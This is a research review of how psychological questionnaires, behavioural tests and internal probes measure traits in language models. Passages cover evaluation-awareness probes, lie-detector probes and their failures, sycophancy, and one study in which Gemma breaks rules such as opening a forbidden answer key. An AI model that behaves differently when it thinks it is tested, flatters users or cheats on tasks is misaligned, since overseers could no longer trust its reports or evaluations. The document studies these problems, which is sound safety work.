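Researchers also give psychological questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) applied a multitrait-multimethod matrix to 18 models, using the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In the best models, scores for the same trait on two inventories correlated at .90 on average. But both inventories ask for ratings of short statements on a five-point scale, so the two methods are almost the same, and by Campbell and Fiske's standards this result is closer to reliability than to convergent validity. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour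 on several tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. The self-descriptions were stable, but only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### A questionnaire written for language models

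Han and colleagues' result could mean that a language model's self-reports are uninformative, or just that the Big Five are the wrong traits for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to resolve this ambiguity by writing 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. In the 240 direct items, the model rates a statement from 1 to 5, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The other 60 describe a situation, and the model picks which of four responses it would be most likely to give.

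In March 2026, Contreras gave every item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, always in a new conversation, and averaged the answers. A factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, produced five traits from 100 of the direct items:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
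- guardedness (caution, and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (original and confident answers)
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help)

These scales have excellent reliability by the usual standards. Their internal consistency across the 25 models was at least .93, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the last 15 at .965 or higher.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary prompts, including a question about when the Roman Empire fell and a request for a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence. Each model responded to each prompt five times, giving 2,500 responses. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on five statements, one for each trait, but no judge rated responses from its own developer's models. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the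 same statements, with a median of 37 ratings per model.

The table gives the correlations across the 25 models. The last column corrects the first for unreliability in both measures.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
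| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

The average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Noise in the ratings explains only a small part of this low correlation. Given the reliabilities, the maximum expected correlation is between .55 and .78, depending on the trait, and the average correlation is still only about .15 after correcting for unreliability.

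People and AI judges agreed much better, at .51. The models evidently differ in ways that observers can see, so there were differences a valid self-report could have predicted. But .51 is a high standard for a questionnaire, because people and AI judges read responses to the same prompts and rated them on the same five statements. Their agreement is closer to that between two raters than between two methods.

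The individual correlations are very imprecise. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant, and the confidence intervals for all five correlations between self-reports and people's ratings included zero.

### Verbosity and guardedness

Verbosity is the only trait on which self-reports seem to agree with people's ratings. The correlation was .40, which is 71% of the .56 maximum expected given the ratings' reliability of only .31. Self-reported verbosity correlated at .35 with the number of offers of further help in a model's responses but at only .12 with the number of words, so it doesn't seem to predict length. This makes sense, since most of the verbosity items are about unrequested additions and few are about length.

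Much of this result may come from one model, though. GPT-5.4 Nano scored 3.7 standard deviations below average on self-reported verbosity, and people gave it the lowest verbosity rating of all 25 models. The correlation is about .35 in the published standardised scores, slightly lower than in the main analysis, and falls to about .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. Contreras also calculated the correlation separately for each prompt and found an average of .22, which was significant across the 20 prompts. But all 20 correlations use the same 25 self-report scores, so an unusual model can affect all of them.

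Noise is a much less plausible explanation for the mismatch between self-reports and people's ratings of guardedness. Of all the traits, guardedness had the most reliable human ratings and the closest agreement between people and the AI judges. A valid questionnaire could have correlated with people's ratings at up to .78, but the observed correlation was −.14, with an interval from −.49 to .16. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports put it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

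Contreras suggests that developers train models to describe themselves as careful, however cautious they actually are. That would explain uniformly high scores, but the models' average self-ratings for guardedness ranged from 2.77 to 4.67 on the five-point scale, so the training would have to affect some models' self-descriptions much more than others'.

The questionnaire and the ratings may also measure different things. Only six of the 16 guardedness items are about declining requests or worrying about misuse. The rest mostly describe a neutral, impersonal style, such as being "functional rather than personable". People instead rated whether the response "held back from fully engaging with what was asked", and only four of the 20 prompts were meant to test caution. On those four, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was .35, with an interval from −.05 to .62. Contreras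 treats this result as an idea for further research because it is based on only six to nine ratings per model and is not significant after correcting for testing five traits. Self-reported guardedness may still predict how a model responds when there is a reason to be guarded.

### Agreeing with every statement

Contreras wrote about half of the questionnaire's direct items in reverse so that a tendency to agree with any statement would cancel out, but this balance was gone after the factor analysis. According to the published scoring key, a model scores higher on responsiveness by disagreeing with each of its 29 items, and higher on deference by disagreeing with each of its 26. On the other three traits, a model scores higher by agreeing with every item.

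One responsiveness item is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification". Another describes following instructions exactly, even when a different approach would be better. These are close to opposites, but disagreeing with either raises the score, so a model that tends to disagree with statements of any kind would appear responsive.

This tendency to agree with questionnaire items is method variance, and it could help explain why the scores were so consistent but predicted behaviour so poorly. It can't be the whole explanation, because models that scored high on guardedness did not reliably score high on boldness or verbosity, as they would have if the scores reflected only agreement. Contreras acknowledges that the tendency may have inflated the internal consistency. It also weakens the conclusion that the gap between self-reports and behaviour is a general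 property of language models, since a better-balanced questionnaire might predict behaviour better.

The situation items help here because they don't ask for agreement. Contreras compared them with the direct items on the 12 kinds of behaviour that the questionnaire originally covered, such as refusing requests or hedging. The reversed items should mostly cancel out a tendency to agree in that comparison. The average correlation was −.067, so the direct items and the situation items ranked the models in unrelated orders. Noise could explain some of this, since there were only five situations for each kind of behaviour. Even so, the result differs from the one for people, where Bosson and colleagues' self-esteem questionnaires all agreed fairly well. In language models, much of the disagreement already exists between two kinds of self-report, before anyone looks at behaviour.

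### When AI judges agree with AI self-reports

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's, although the judges and the people agreed at .59. This could reflect shared method variance, because the self-reports and the judges' ratings both come from language models. Developers train these models in similar ways, perhaps towards a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If shared method variance is the cause, a researcher who checked self-reports only against AI judges would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire works.

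The difference between .53 and .18 was statistically significant (p = .042), but it is weak evidence of a shared method. The judges rated all 2,500 responses and people rated only 300, so people's ratings are noisier and should correlate less with anything. The difference was also the only significant one of its kind among five traits, with no correction for multiple tests. On verbosity, self-reports agreed better with people's ratings than with the judges'.

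A stricter test is whether a single trait, with no shared method, could produce all three correlations. Let *s*, *j* and *h* be the loadings of the self-reports, the judges' ratings and the human ratings on that trait, all of them between 0 and 1. The expected correlations are then:

- self-reports and people: *s* × *h*
- self-reports and judges: *s* × *j*
- people and judges: *h* × *j*

Multiplying the last two gives *s* × *h* × *j*², which can't be larger than *s* × *h* because *j*² can't be more than 1. If a single trait explains all three correlations, the one between self-reports and people must therefore be at least as large as the product of the other two, which is .53 × .59, or about .31 (.32 before rounding). The observed correlation was .18, about .14 too low. Random error can't explain the gap, because it only makes the loadings smaller, and the rule holds for loadings of any size.

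This would rule out a single trait if the correlations were exact, but each comes from only 25 models. The interval for the correlation of .18 runs from −.21 to .46, which includes .32. Contreras resampled the models to estimate the uncertainty in the whole comparison, and the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall of −.14 runs from −.36 to .07. If the shortfall stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 60 models, and a study would need about 120 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These figures are optimistic, because several models from one developer provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

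Contreras ruled out the possibility that the AI judges and the self-reports agreed because both favour long, heavily formatted or enthusiastic responses. The correlation between them rose from .53 to .67 after adjustment for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The AI judges did rely heavily on length when they rated verbosity. Their verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings.

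An earlier version of the analysis failed to reverse some items before averaging them, and its scores allowed the single-trait explanation to be formally rejected. The corrected scores no longer justify rejecting it.

### Specific intentions and broad traits

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether Fishbein and Ajzen's advice to match a measure to the behaviour also works for language models. They adapted a questionnaire from the theory of planned behaviour, Ajzen's account of how attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape a person's intentions. The items ask about one policy in one task, for instance whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. The researchers compared this questionnaire with a Big Five inventory in 11 models on four tasks:

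- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry a penalty.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, sees a user's conflicting opinion and answers again. The score is how often it changes its answer.
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions, states its confidence, and states it again on review.
- Implicit bias: the model pairs words with social groups, in a text version of the IAT that doesn't use response times.

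Each task had two versions of the specific questionnaire, each asking about a different policy. For sycophancy, one policy was to use independent judgment and the other was to defer when uncertain. The researchers ran both versions under 27 settings, which combined three short system prompts (standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant"), three levels of randomness and three random seeds. This gave about 54 observations for each model and task. The behaviour score measured how closely the model followed the policy in the questionnaire.

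The questionnaire and the task were part of the same conversation in one condition and in separate conversations, with nothing carried over, in the other. The table gives the average correlation within a model. The last column shows how consistently each model behaved in the two conditions.

| Task | Specific questionnaire, same conversation | Specific questionnaire, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Behaviour in one condition with behaviour in the other |
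|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .07 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .06 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .06 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.03 | .98 |

Across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, scores on the specific questionnaire had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour in the same conversation, while Big Five scores predicted essentially none of the behaviour. The .40 correlation is close to the .47 that a well-known meta-analysis found between people's intentions and their behaviour.

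The comparison favours the specific questionnaire, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. That questionnaire came in two versions, and switching between them could change both the answers and the behaviour score. The Big Five inventory had only one version, so its scores within a model could vary only with the system prompt, the level of randomness and the seed. When the researchers repeated the same setting in a separate conversation, the two openness scores correlated at .01, and no other trait's correlation exceeded .10. Scores this inconsistent can't predict behaviour, whether or not the Big Five are suitable traits for language models.

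A fairer test gave the models characters to play, such as a former Olympic discus thrower or a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. With 30 such characters, openness scores became much more consistent between conversations (.61), but within the same conversation they still correlated at only .21 with risk-taking and close to zero with honesty and bias.

The characters did not help the specific questionnaire either. Self-reports became more stable, but in separate conversations their correlation with behaviour fell from .53 to .38 for honesty and rose only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy. Han and colleagues had found a similar result when they told models to be agreeable. The models' self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but their sycophancy hardly changed.

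### How a questionnaire left in the conversation creates agreement

A language model generates each response from all the text in the conversation so far. If the model has just answered questions about using independent judgment, its responses to the moral dilemmas are also based on those questions and answers. They can work like a mild instruction to follow the policy the answers describe, although nobody has told the model to follow it.

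The questionnaires had a large effect on sycophancy. The models changed their answers in almost 0% of cases after the questionnaire on independent judgment, in 43% after the one on deferring, and in 55% in a separate conversation with no questionnaire. The self-reports were fairly consistent between the two conditions (.59), so the correlation disappeared mainly because the behaviour changed. The correlation of .47 is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a user who never gives it a questionnaire. A safety test that put the questionnaire and the behavioural test in one conversation could also make a sycophantic model look independent.

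The questionnaires also affected risk-taking. The models turned over 8.9 cards on average without a questionnaire, 8.1 after questions about avoiding losses, and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains. Even the Big Five inventory, which mentions neither cards nor disagreement, had an effect. With it in the conversation, the models turned over 13.2 cards and changed their answers to only 17% of the dilemmas.

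Something similar may happen in people, since task order affected the correlations in Bosson and colleagues' study. But researchers can't erase a person's memory of a questionnaire the way they can clear a model's by starting a new conversation.

The questions and the model's own answers both stayed in the conversation, so it isn't clear which have the larger effect. Researchers could find out by keeping the questions and deleting or changing the answers.

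Correlations that persist across separate conversations can't come from shared text. Kocielnik and colleagues think they reflect a common cause inside the model, but they did not try to observe it directly, for example with internal probes. The correlation for implicit bias has a simpler interpretation. The questionnaire described two policies, sorting words without bias and sorting them quickly and intuitively. The models' behaviour was strongly stereotyped whichever policy was described, so it always matched the intuitive policy better. If a model endorsed the unbiased policy more, its self-reports and behaviour scores would move in opposite directions, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

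Kocielnik and colleagues compare this result to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. That comparison implies that a model becomes more biased as its stated intention to be fair gets stronger, but the data show little sign of this. When they compared the two versions of the questionnaire under the same setting, using the plain bias score, the correlation was only .16. The models endorse fairness and still produce stereotyped pairings. This is an important failure of self-report, but it can occur without any link between how strongly a model endorses fairness and how stereotyped its pairings are.

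The honesty result depends heavily on a few models. In separate conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was .86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, .95 for Qwen 235B and .97 for Llama 3.3 70B, but no more than .15 for seven of the other models. This correlation is also harder to interpret than those for the other tasks, because the two honesty policies (stating well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable) aren't opposites. Over all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

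The confidence intervals in this study are also too narrow. For every task except risk-taking, the observations formed two clusters, one for each policy, with no clear relationship inside either cluster. A correlation from two clusters is mostly a single comparison between two policies, even if each cluster contains 27 points. Showing that a model's behaviour follows its stated intentions in general would require many more policies per task.

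### Comparing models with each other and comparing one model across settings

Contreras and Kocielnik et al. both report correlations between self-reports and behaviour, but the correlations measure different things. Contreras uses one data point per model, so a positive correlation means that models with higher self-reported verbosity tend to be more verbose. Kocielnik et al. calculate a separate correlation for each model, with one data point per setting and policy, and then average the results. A positive correlation for a model means that its measured behaviour tends to increase when its self-report does.

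Self-ratings and behaviour can be negatively correlated across models but positively correlated within each model, or the reverse. Suppose three models rate their own caution at 2, 3 and 4, and refuse 30%, 20% and 10% of ambiguous requests. The correlation across models is −1. But if a stricter system prompt raises every model's self-rating and refusal rate, the correlation within each model is positive.

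In Kocielnik and colleagues' data, the relationships within models differed from those across models. Within a model, neuroticism had no relationship with avoiding risk (a standardised coefficient of −.05). Across the 11 models, the coefficient was .63, so models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks. For honesty, the specific questionnaire had a coefficient of .47 within models and .14 across them. With only 11 models, the estimates across models are rough, and openness strongly predicted bias in the opposite direction from the one expected.

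Reliability also depends on the unit of analysis. Contreras's scales had internal consistencies of at least .93 across models, but internal consistency across the 30 runs of a single model was usually near zero, because repeated runs differ only by chance.

This weakens the evidence from Han and colleagues, who also analysed each model separately, over 27 settings that differed in randomness, seed and system prompt. If a model's Big Five scores vary between settings mostly by chance, their relationships with behaviour will be in the expected direction about half the time, which is roughly what Han and colleagues found. The result provides little evidence about whether models that rate themselves as more agreeable are more sycophantic than other models. The relationships matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance in only one model, Qwen 235B, at 82%.

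Serapio-García and colleagues also calculated correlations within models, across 1,250 variations of the prompt. The prompts used 50 short biographies and told the model to respond in a way that matched each one. A correlation of .90 means that a model given the same biography gets similar scores on both inventories. This is evidence that it can play a character consistently, but not that it has a personality of its own.

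Neither type of correlation shows whether a particular model's self-report is accurate, which is what someone who wants to use that model needs to know. Suppose three models state that they change their answers under pressure 5%, 10% and 15% of the time, and the true figures are 45%, 50% and 55%. The correlation across models is perfect, but every self-report is 40 percentage points too low. The same could happen within one model if its stated and true rates rose together from setting to setting. In contrast, if all three models changed their answers about half the time and said so, each self-report would be accurate, but the correlation could be zero because the models would hardly differ.

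Researchers can measure the accuracy of a self-report only if it is in the same units as the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues' intention scale runs from 1 to 7, while their sycophancy score is a percentage, so the difference between the two can't be calculated. A researcher could instead ask a model how often it will change its answer when a user disagrees, measure how often it does so in separate conversations, and subtract one figure from the other.

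## Adding internal probes to self-reports and behavioural tests of AI models

A language model's self-reports and its behaviour on a test are both text, so anything that affects how the model writes can affect both. Researchers with access to the model's inner workings can add a measure that doesn't depend on its answers. Each layer of the model represents every token (a word or part of a word) in a conversation as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates a property from these numbers, such as whether the model is treating the conversation as a test.

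### How researchers train and score a probe

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models. For wellbeing, they told the model to be happy in one system prompt and sad in another, and collected its responses to 20 to 24 neutral questions. They averaged the activations over each response, then subtracted the average for sad responses from the average for happy ones. After some rescaling, this difference gives a weight, *w*, for each activation, *h*. The score for a new response is a weighted sum:

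score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in happy responses and (1, 2) in sad ones. Ignoring the rescaling, the weights are (2, −1). The average happy response scores 5 and the average sad one scores 0. A new response with activations (2, 1) scores 3, which is slightly closer to the happy average.

Another common type of probe is a logistic regression. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives its formula as P = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *w*·*h* is the same weighted sum, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Here a program searches for the weights that best predict the labels in the training examples. With either type, a researcher who wants a yes-or-no verdict must choose a threshold.

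Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is .50 for guessing. If the two groups are equally large and have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, an AUROC of .70 corresponds to a correlation of about .35 between score and label, and an AUROC of .90 to about .67.

Every layer has its own activations, so researchers train a probe on each layer and keep the best. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers. It selected one probe per training set by AUROC on a separate benchmark, and compared the probes with random directions and simple rules based on prompt length. These checks matter because the best of 80 probes will score well partly by chance.

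### What else a probe can detect

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of examples it is trained on. If a system prompt told the model to lie in all the false examples and none of the true ones, the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. Two probes for different traits could correlate because both training sets have this flaw, just as two IATs can correlate because they use the same sorting procedure.

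von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth or deception, which differ mainly in their training examples. They built test sets that separate truth from features that usually accompany it. In one, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. In another, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. A third uses earlier examples to make false answers more likely than true ones. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all of them after training on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with instructions, so better training examples can remove some of this method variance.

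Probes for the same property can also disagree with each other. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test. They checked whether ten probes, all trained on the original model, could predict the symbol. On real users' conversations, one probe had an AUROC of .48 and another had .79. The weaker probe was trained on prompts that state the context outright, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The stronger one was trained on the original model's reasoning, labelled by whether it mentioned a test.

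A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the text researchers read the activations. On a set of reasoning problems, the weaker probe's AUROC was .93 just before the model began to reason and .43 when it began. Even the .93 is weak evidence, because every prompt in this set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of .97.

The choice of layer can have a similar effect. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a probe for detecting test prompts in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model had an AUROC of about .8 in the earliest layers and about .5 after that. When they averaged the score over all tokens instead of using only the last token's, the middle layers also separated the prompts.

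The choice of the probe's threshold doesn't affect AUROCs or correlations, but it can change every classification. Martorell and Bianchi found that asking a model to rate its state shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of its last response shifted the score just as much. A threshold chosen on ordinary responses could therefore classify almost every conversation the same way once someone asks a question.

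A probe can have any of these problems and still give consistent results. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that personality scores from activations are more stable than questionnaire scores when the prompt changes. But a probe that always detects the same irrelevant feature would also be stable, so this stability doesn't show that the scores measure personality.

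### Internal bias, association tests and decisions

Researchers compared internal measures with behaviour before chatbots became common. Early language programs represented each word as a fixed list of numbers, called a word embedding. A test modelled on the IAT measured whether, for example, men's names were closer than women's names to words about careers. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues compared these scores with bias in programs that used the embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and often found a negative correlation or none.

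The two measures disagreed partly because they often targeted different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using the same words in both measures. The correlations became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed near zero for detecting hate speech.

Shared material can also make two measures agree. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both measures used the same dataset. When the internal measure used a different dataset, the squared correlation was only .025 (a correlation of about .16 in absolute value), so much of the earlier agreement evidently depended on the shared dataset.

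Researchers can run a text version of the IAT on chatbots. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model pairs each word in a list with one of two names or groups. If it assigns seven wedding words to Julia and seven office words to Ben, the bias score is 1, the maximum. If three of Julia's seven words are wedding words and six of Ben's seven are office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or .29. In a separate decision task, the model might write profiles of Julia and Ben, then choose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management.

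GPT-4 passed the tests of explicit bias. For instance, it chose "not enough info" on 98% of questions that didn't contain enough information to answer. Yet in a typical response to the association task, it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". Across eight models, both the association task and the decision task showed significant average effects for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

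These are averages, so Bai and colleagues also tested whether the association score predicted individual decisions by GPT-4. Each one-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings could have influenced the decision, as the questionnaires did in Kocielnik and colleagues' study. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that association scores were an unreliable guide to biased decisions.

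The association score also correlated at .36 with bias in embeddings of the same prompts, and at .72 after averaging by category. But the embeddings came from a different OpenAI model, because outsiders can't see GPT-4's activations. The correlation suggests that the two models learned similar stereotypes, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4's internal representations match its behaviour.

### Probes compared with what models say

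Martorell and Bianchi came closest to a multitrait-multimethod matrix for internal states. Each of their eight models had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9, then removed the question before the next turn. They compared each rating with the probe's reading for the same state, both during the response before the question and as the model began to answer it.

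A one-standard-deviation difference in the probe score before the question went with a difference of only .02 to .11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. For the probe score at the start of the answer, the range was .09 to .33. The rating is therefore weak evidence of the state the model was in before the question.

Campbell and Fiske's second criterion requires a rating of happiness to agree better with the happiness probe than with the other three probes. Even at the start of the answer, a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and choosing among the four probes at random would give about eight. The average result was somewhat better than chance, and happiness passed in five of the eight models, but the ratings had very little discriminant validity.

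Ratings of different states also correlated with one another more strongly than the probe scores did, at .23 on average, compared with −.10 for the probe scores before the question and .02 after it. Models' ratings of themselves were associated with their ratings of the user, at .27 to .38. A general impression of the conversation could explain some of this overlap, like the halo effect in teachers' ratings.

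The probes still picked up more than noise. Researchers can steer a model by adding a probe's direction to its activations while it generates text. When Martorell and Bianchi did this, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 cases. The direction can influence the rating even though differences along it explain very little of how ratings normally vary.

Heidari and colleagues compared a probe with what models say unprompted. In all six models, the probe separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above .7 at the best layer. They then collected three responses from each model to each of 1,000 test prompts, and an AI judge rated how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. The ratings hardly correlated with the probe scores. The highest correlation for any model and layer was below .19, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated with the ratings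 at least as strongly as the probe did.

This doesn't establish that the internal signal and the model's statements are unrelated. All 1,000 prompts came from a test of honesty, so the comparison didn't include the difference the probe could detect, between tests and real conversations. The judge's ratings also hardly varied, since at least 93.9% of each model's responses received a 0. If each response counts as a separate observation, a probe that ranked every response rated above 0 ahead of all the others would reach a rank correlation of only about .39 in Qwen3-32B, where 5.3% of ratings were above 0. In the Nemotron model, where 0.17% were, the maximum would be about .07. Steering along the probe's direction also raised the ratings by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

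Two models can rank in opposite orders depending on whether researchers ask them about a test or count how often they mention it unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test situations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 had mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases without being asked, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%.

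### Studies that combine more kinds of measure

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared three Claude models' stated preferences with their choices. They asked the models what they would most like to talk about, then placed them in a virtual building with four rooms. One room contained letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. In some of the 90 sessions, the room with favourite topics cost 20 coins to enter and the room with criticism cost 2. Choices generally agreed with stated preferences, but more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. In a separate experiment, answers to a wellbeing questionnaire shifted after changes that shouldn't matter, such as an instruction to add a flower emoji after every word.

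The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) covers far more models. It asked models to rate how happy a conversation had made them and to say which of two conversations had made them happier. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports that the ratings and comparisons correlated at .47 on average across 42 models. In 12 open models, probes predicted the comparisons with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as a statistical model fitted directly to them (84.6%). But the researchers had trained the probes to predict preferences estimated from those comparisons, so this agreement shows only that the activations contain information about those preferences and doesn't provide independent validation.

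A better test used texts and images that researchers had optimised only to win such comparisons. These also raised the models' self-ratings and made their responses more positive. But a model could produce all of these results by judging how pleasant a person would find something. One of the texts, for example, describes warm sunlight, freshly baked bread and a loved one's hand. Williams argues that the existing experiments don't adequately separate pleasure from preferences, value judgments and role-play. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the measures show some convergent validity but lack tests of discriminant validity.

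*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used all three methods on one model, Gemma 3 27B. In three settings, a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers, and in a fourth the user was in a crisis. An AI judge rated the frustration in the model's replies, probes measured frustration and desperation, and a questionnaire measured negative feelings. Every indicator moved towards distress compared with matched conversations, but the worst setting differed between indicators. The judge and the frustration probe gave their highest readings when the user rejected answers to ordinary requests. The questionnaire score was worst when the user kept changing the requirements, and the desperation probe was highest in the crisis.

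They also gave the model chances to break rules, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. Overall, it misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. An increase of one standard deviation on either probe multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. The judge's frustration ratings did not predict misbehaviour, so the probes added information that the text alone didn't reveal. Steering the model towards desperation did not increase misbehaviour, but the researchers made only small changes.

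Finally, they compared five retrained versions of Gemma with the original on the same conversation histories. Misbehaviour fell more in versions whose frustration probe readings fell more, and the published figures give a correlation of .98. The corresponding correlation for judged frustration is .50. With five models, both correlations are very rough, and the result might only mean that heavier retraining changes everything more. The two versions with the largest falls on the probe also became worse at correcting errors.

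The table compares the main studies of chatbots.

| Study | Properties | Self-report | Behaviour | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 21 stereotypes | Tests of explicit bias | Word pairing, decisions | None |
| Tagliabue and Dung | Preferred topics | Stated topics | Choice of room | None |
| Martorell and Bianchi | Four states | Ratings from 0 to 9 | None scored as a separate measure | Four probes |
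| Heidari and colleagues | Awareness of a test | Unprompted statements | None | One type of probe |
| Center for AI Safety | Wellbeing | Ratings, comparisons | Ending conversations | Trained on the comparisons |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Frustration and related states | Negative feelings only | Rule-breaking, error correction | Frustration, desperation |

Every pair of methods has had some testing, but none of these studies measures several distinct dispositions by self-report, behaviour and probe in the same set of models. Personality research has the same gap. Contreras's matrix compares two questionnaires, and *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) compares internal features for the Big Five traits with behaviour.

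### A design with three dispositions and three methods

Researchers could fill it in by training their own set of models. Suppose the three dispositions are sycophancy, caution and risk-taking. Starting from one model, the researchers train new versions on example conversations in which the assistant gives in to a mistaken user, declines ambiguous requests and accepts gambles, each at a rate of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. Using every combination of rates produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 models, in which the trained degrees of the three dispositions are uncorrelated. Researchers can use a single model with a hidden objective, like the one Marks and colleagues trained in 2025, to test whether a method detects the objective at all, but they need models that differ in degree to calculate correlations.

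Each model reports in a new conversation how often it would give in, decline or gamble. To measure behaviour, the researchers count how often it actually does each in separate conversations that don't resemble the training examples. They also train one probe per disposition on the original model and apply it to all 64 models, at the same layer and token, while each model reads the same texts.

This gives nine scores per model and 36 correlations. The next table condenses them using invented numbers, with reliabilities in parentheses. It assumes that the trained degree has a loading of .4 in the self-reports, .8 in behaviour and .6 in the probes. The self-reports also reflect a shared tendency to endorse whatever the question describes (.7). The probes partly detect this tendency (.3) because their training examples contained first-person statements. The probes also share another irrelevant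 feature (.4).

| Measures | Same disposition | Different dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-reports | (.65) | .49 |
| Two behavioural tests | (.64) | .00 |
| Two probes | (.61) | .25 |
| Self-report and behaviour | .32 | .00 |
| Self-report and probe | .45 | .21 |
| Behaviour and probe | .48 | .00 |
| Trained degree and self-report | .40 | .00 |
| Trained degree and behaviour | .80 | .00 |
| Trained degree and probe | .60 | .00 |

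The column for different dispositions shows method variance. Sycophancy and caution are unrelated in these models, so the correlations between self-reports of the two (.49) and between probes of the two (.25) can only come from the method. The self-reports fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion because .49 is higher than their correlations with other measures of the same disposition (.32 and .45).

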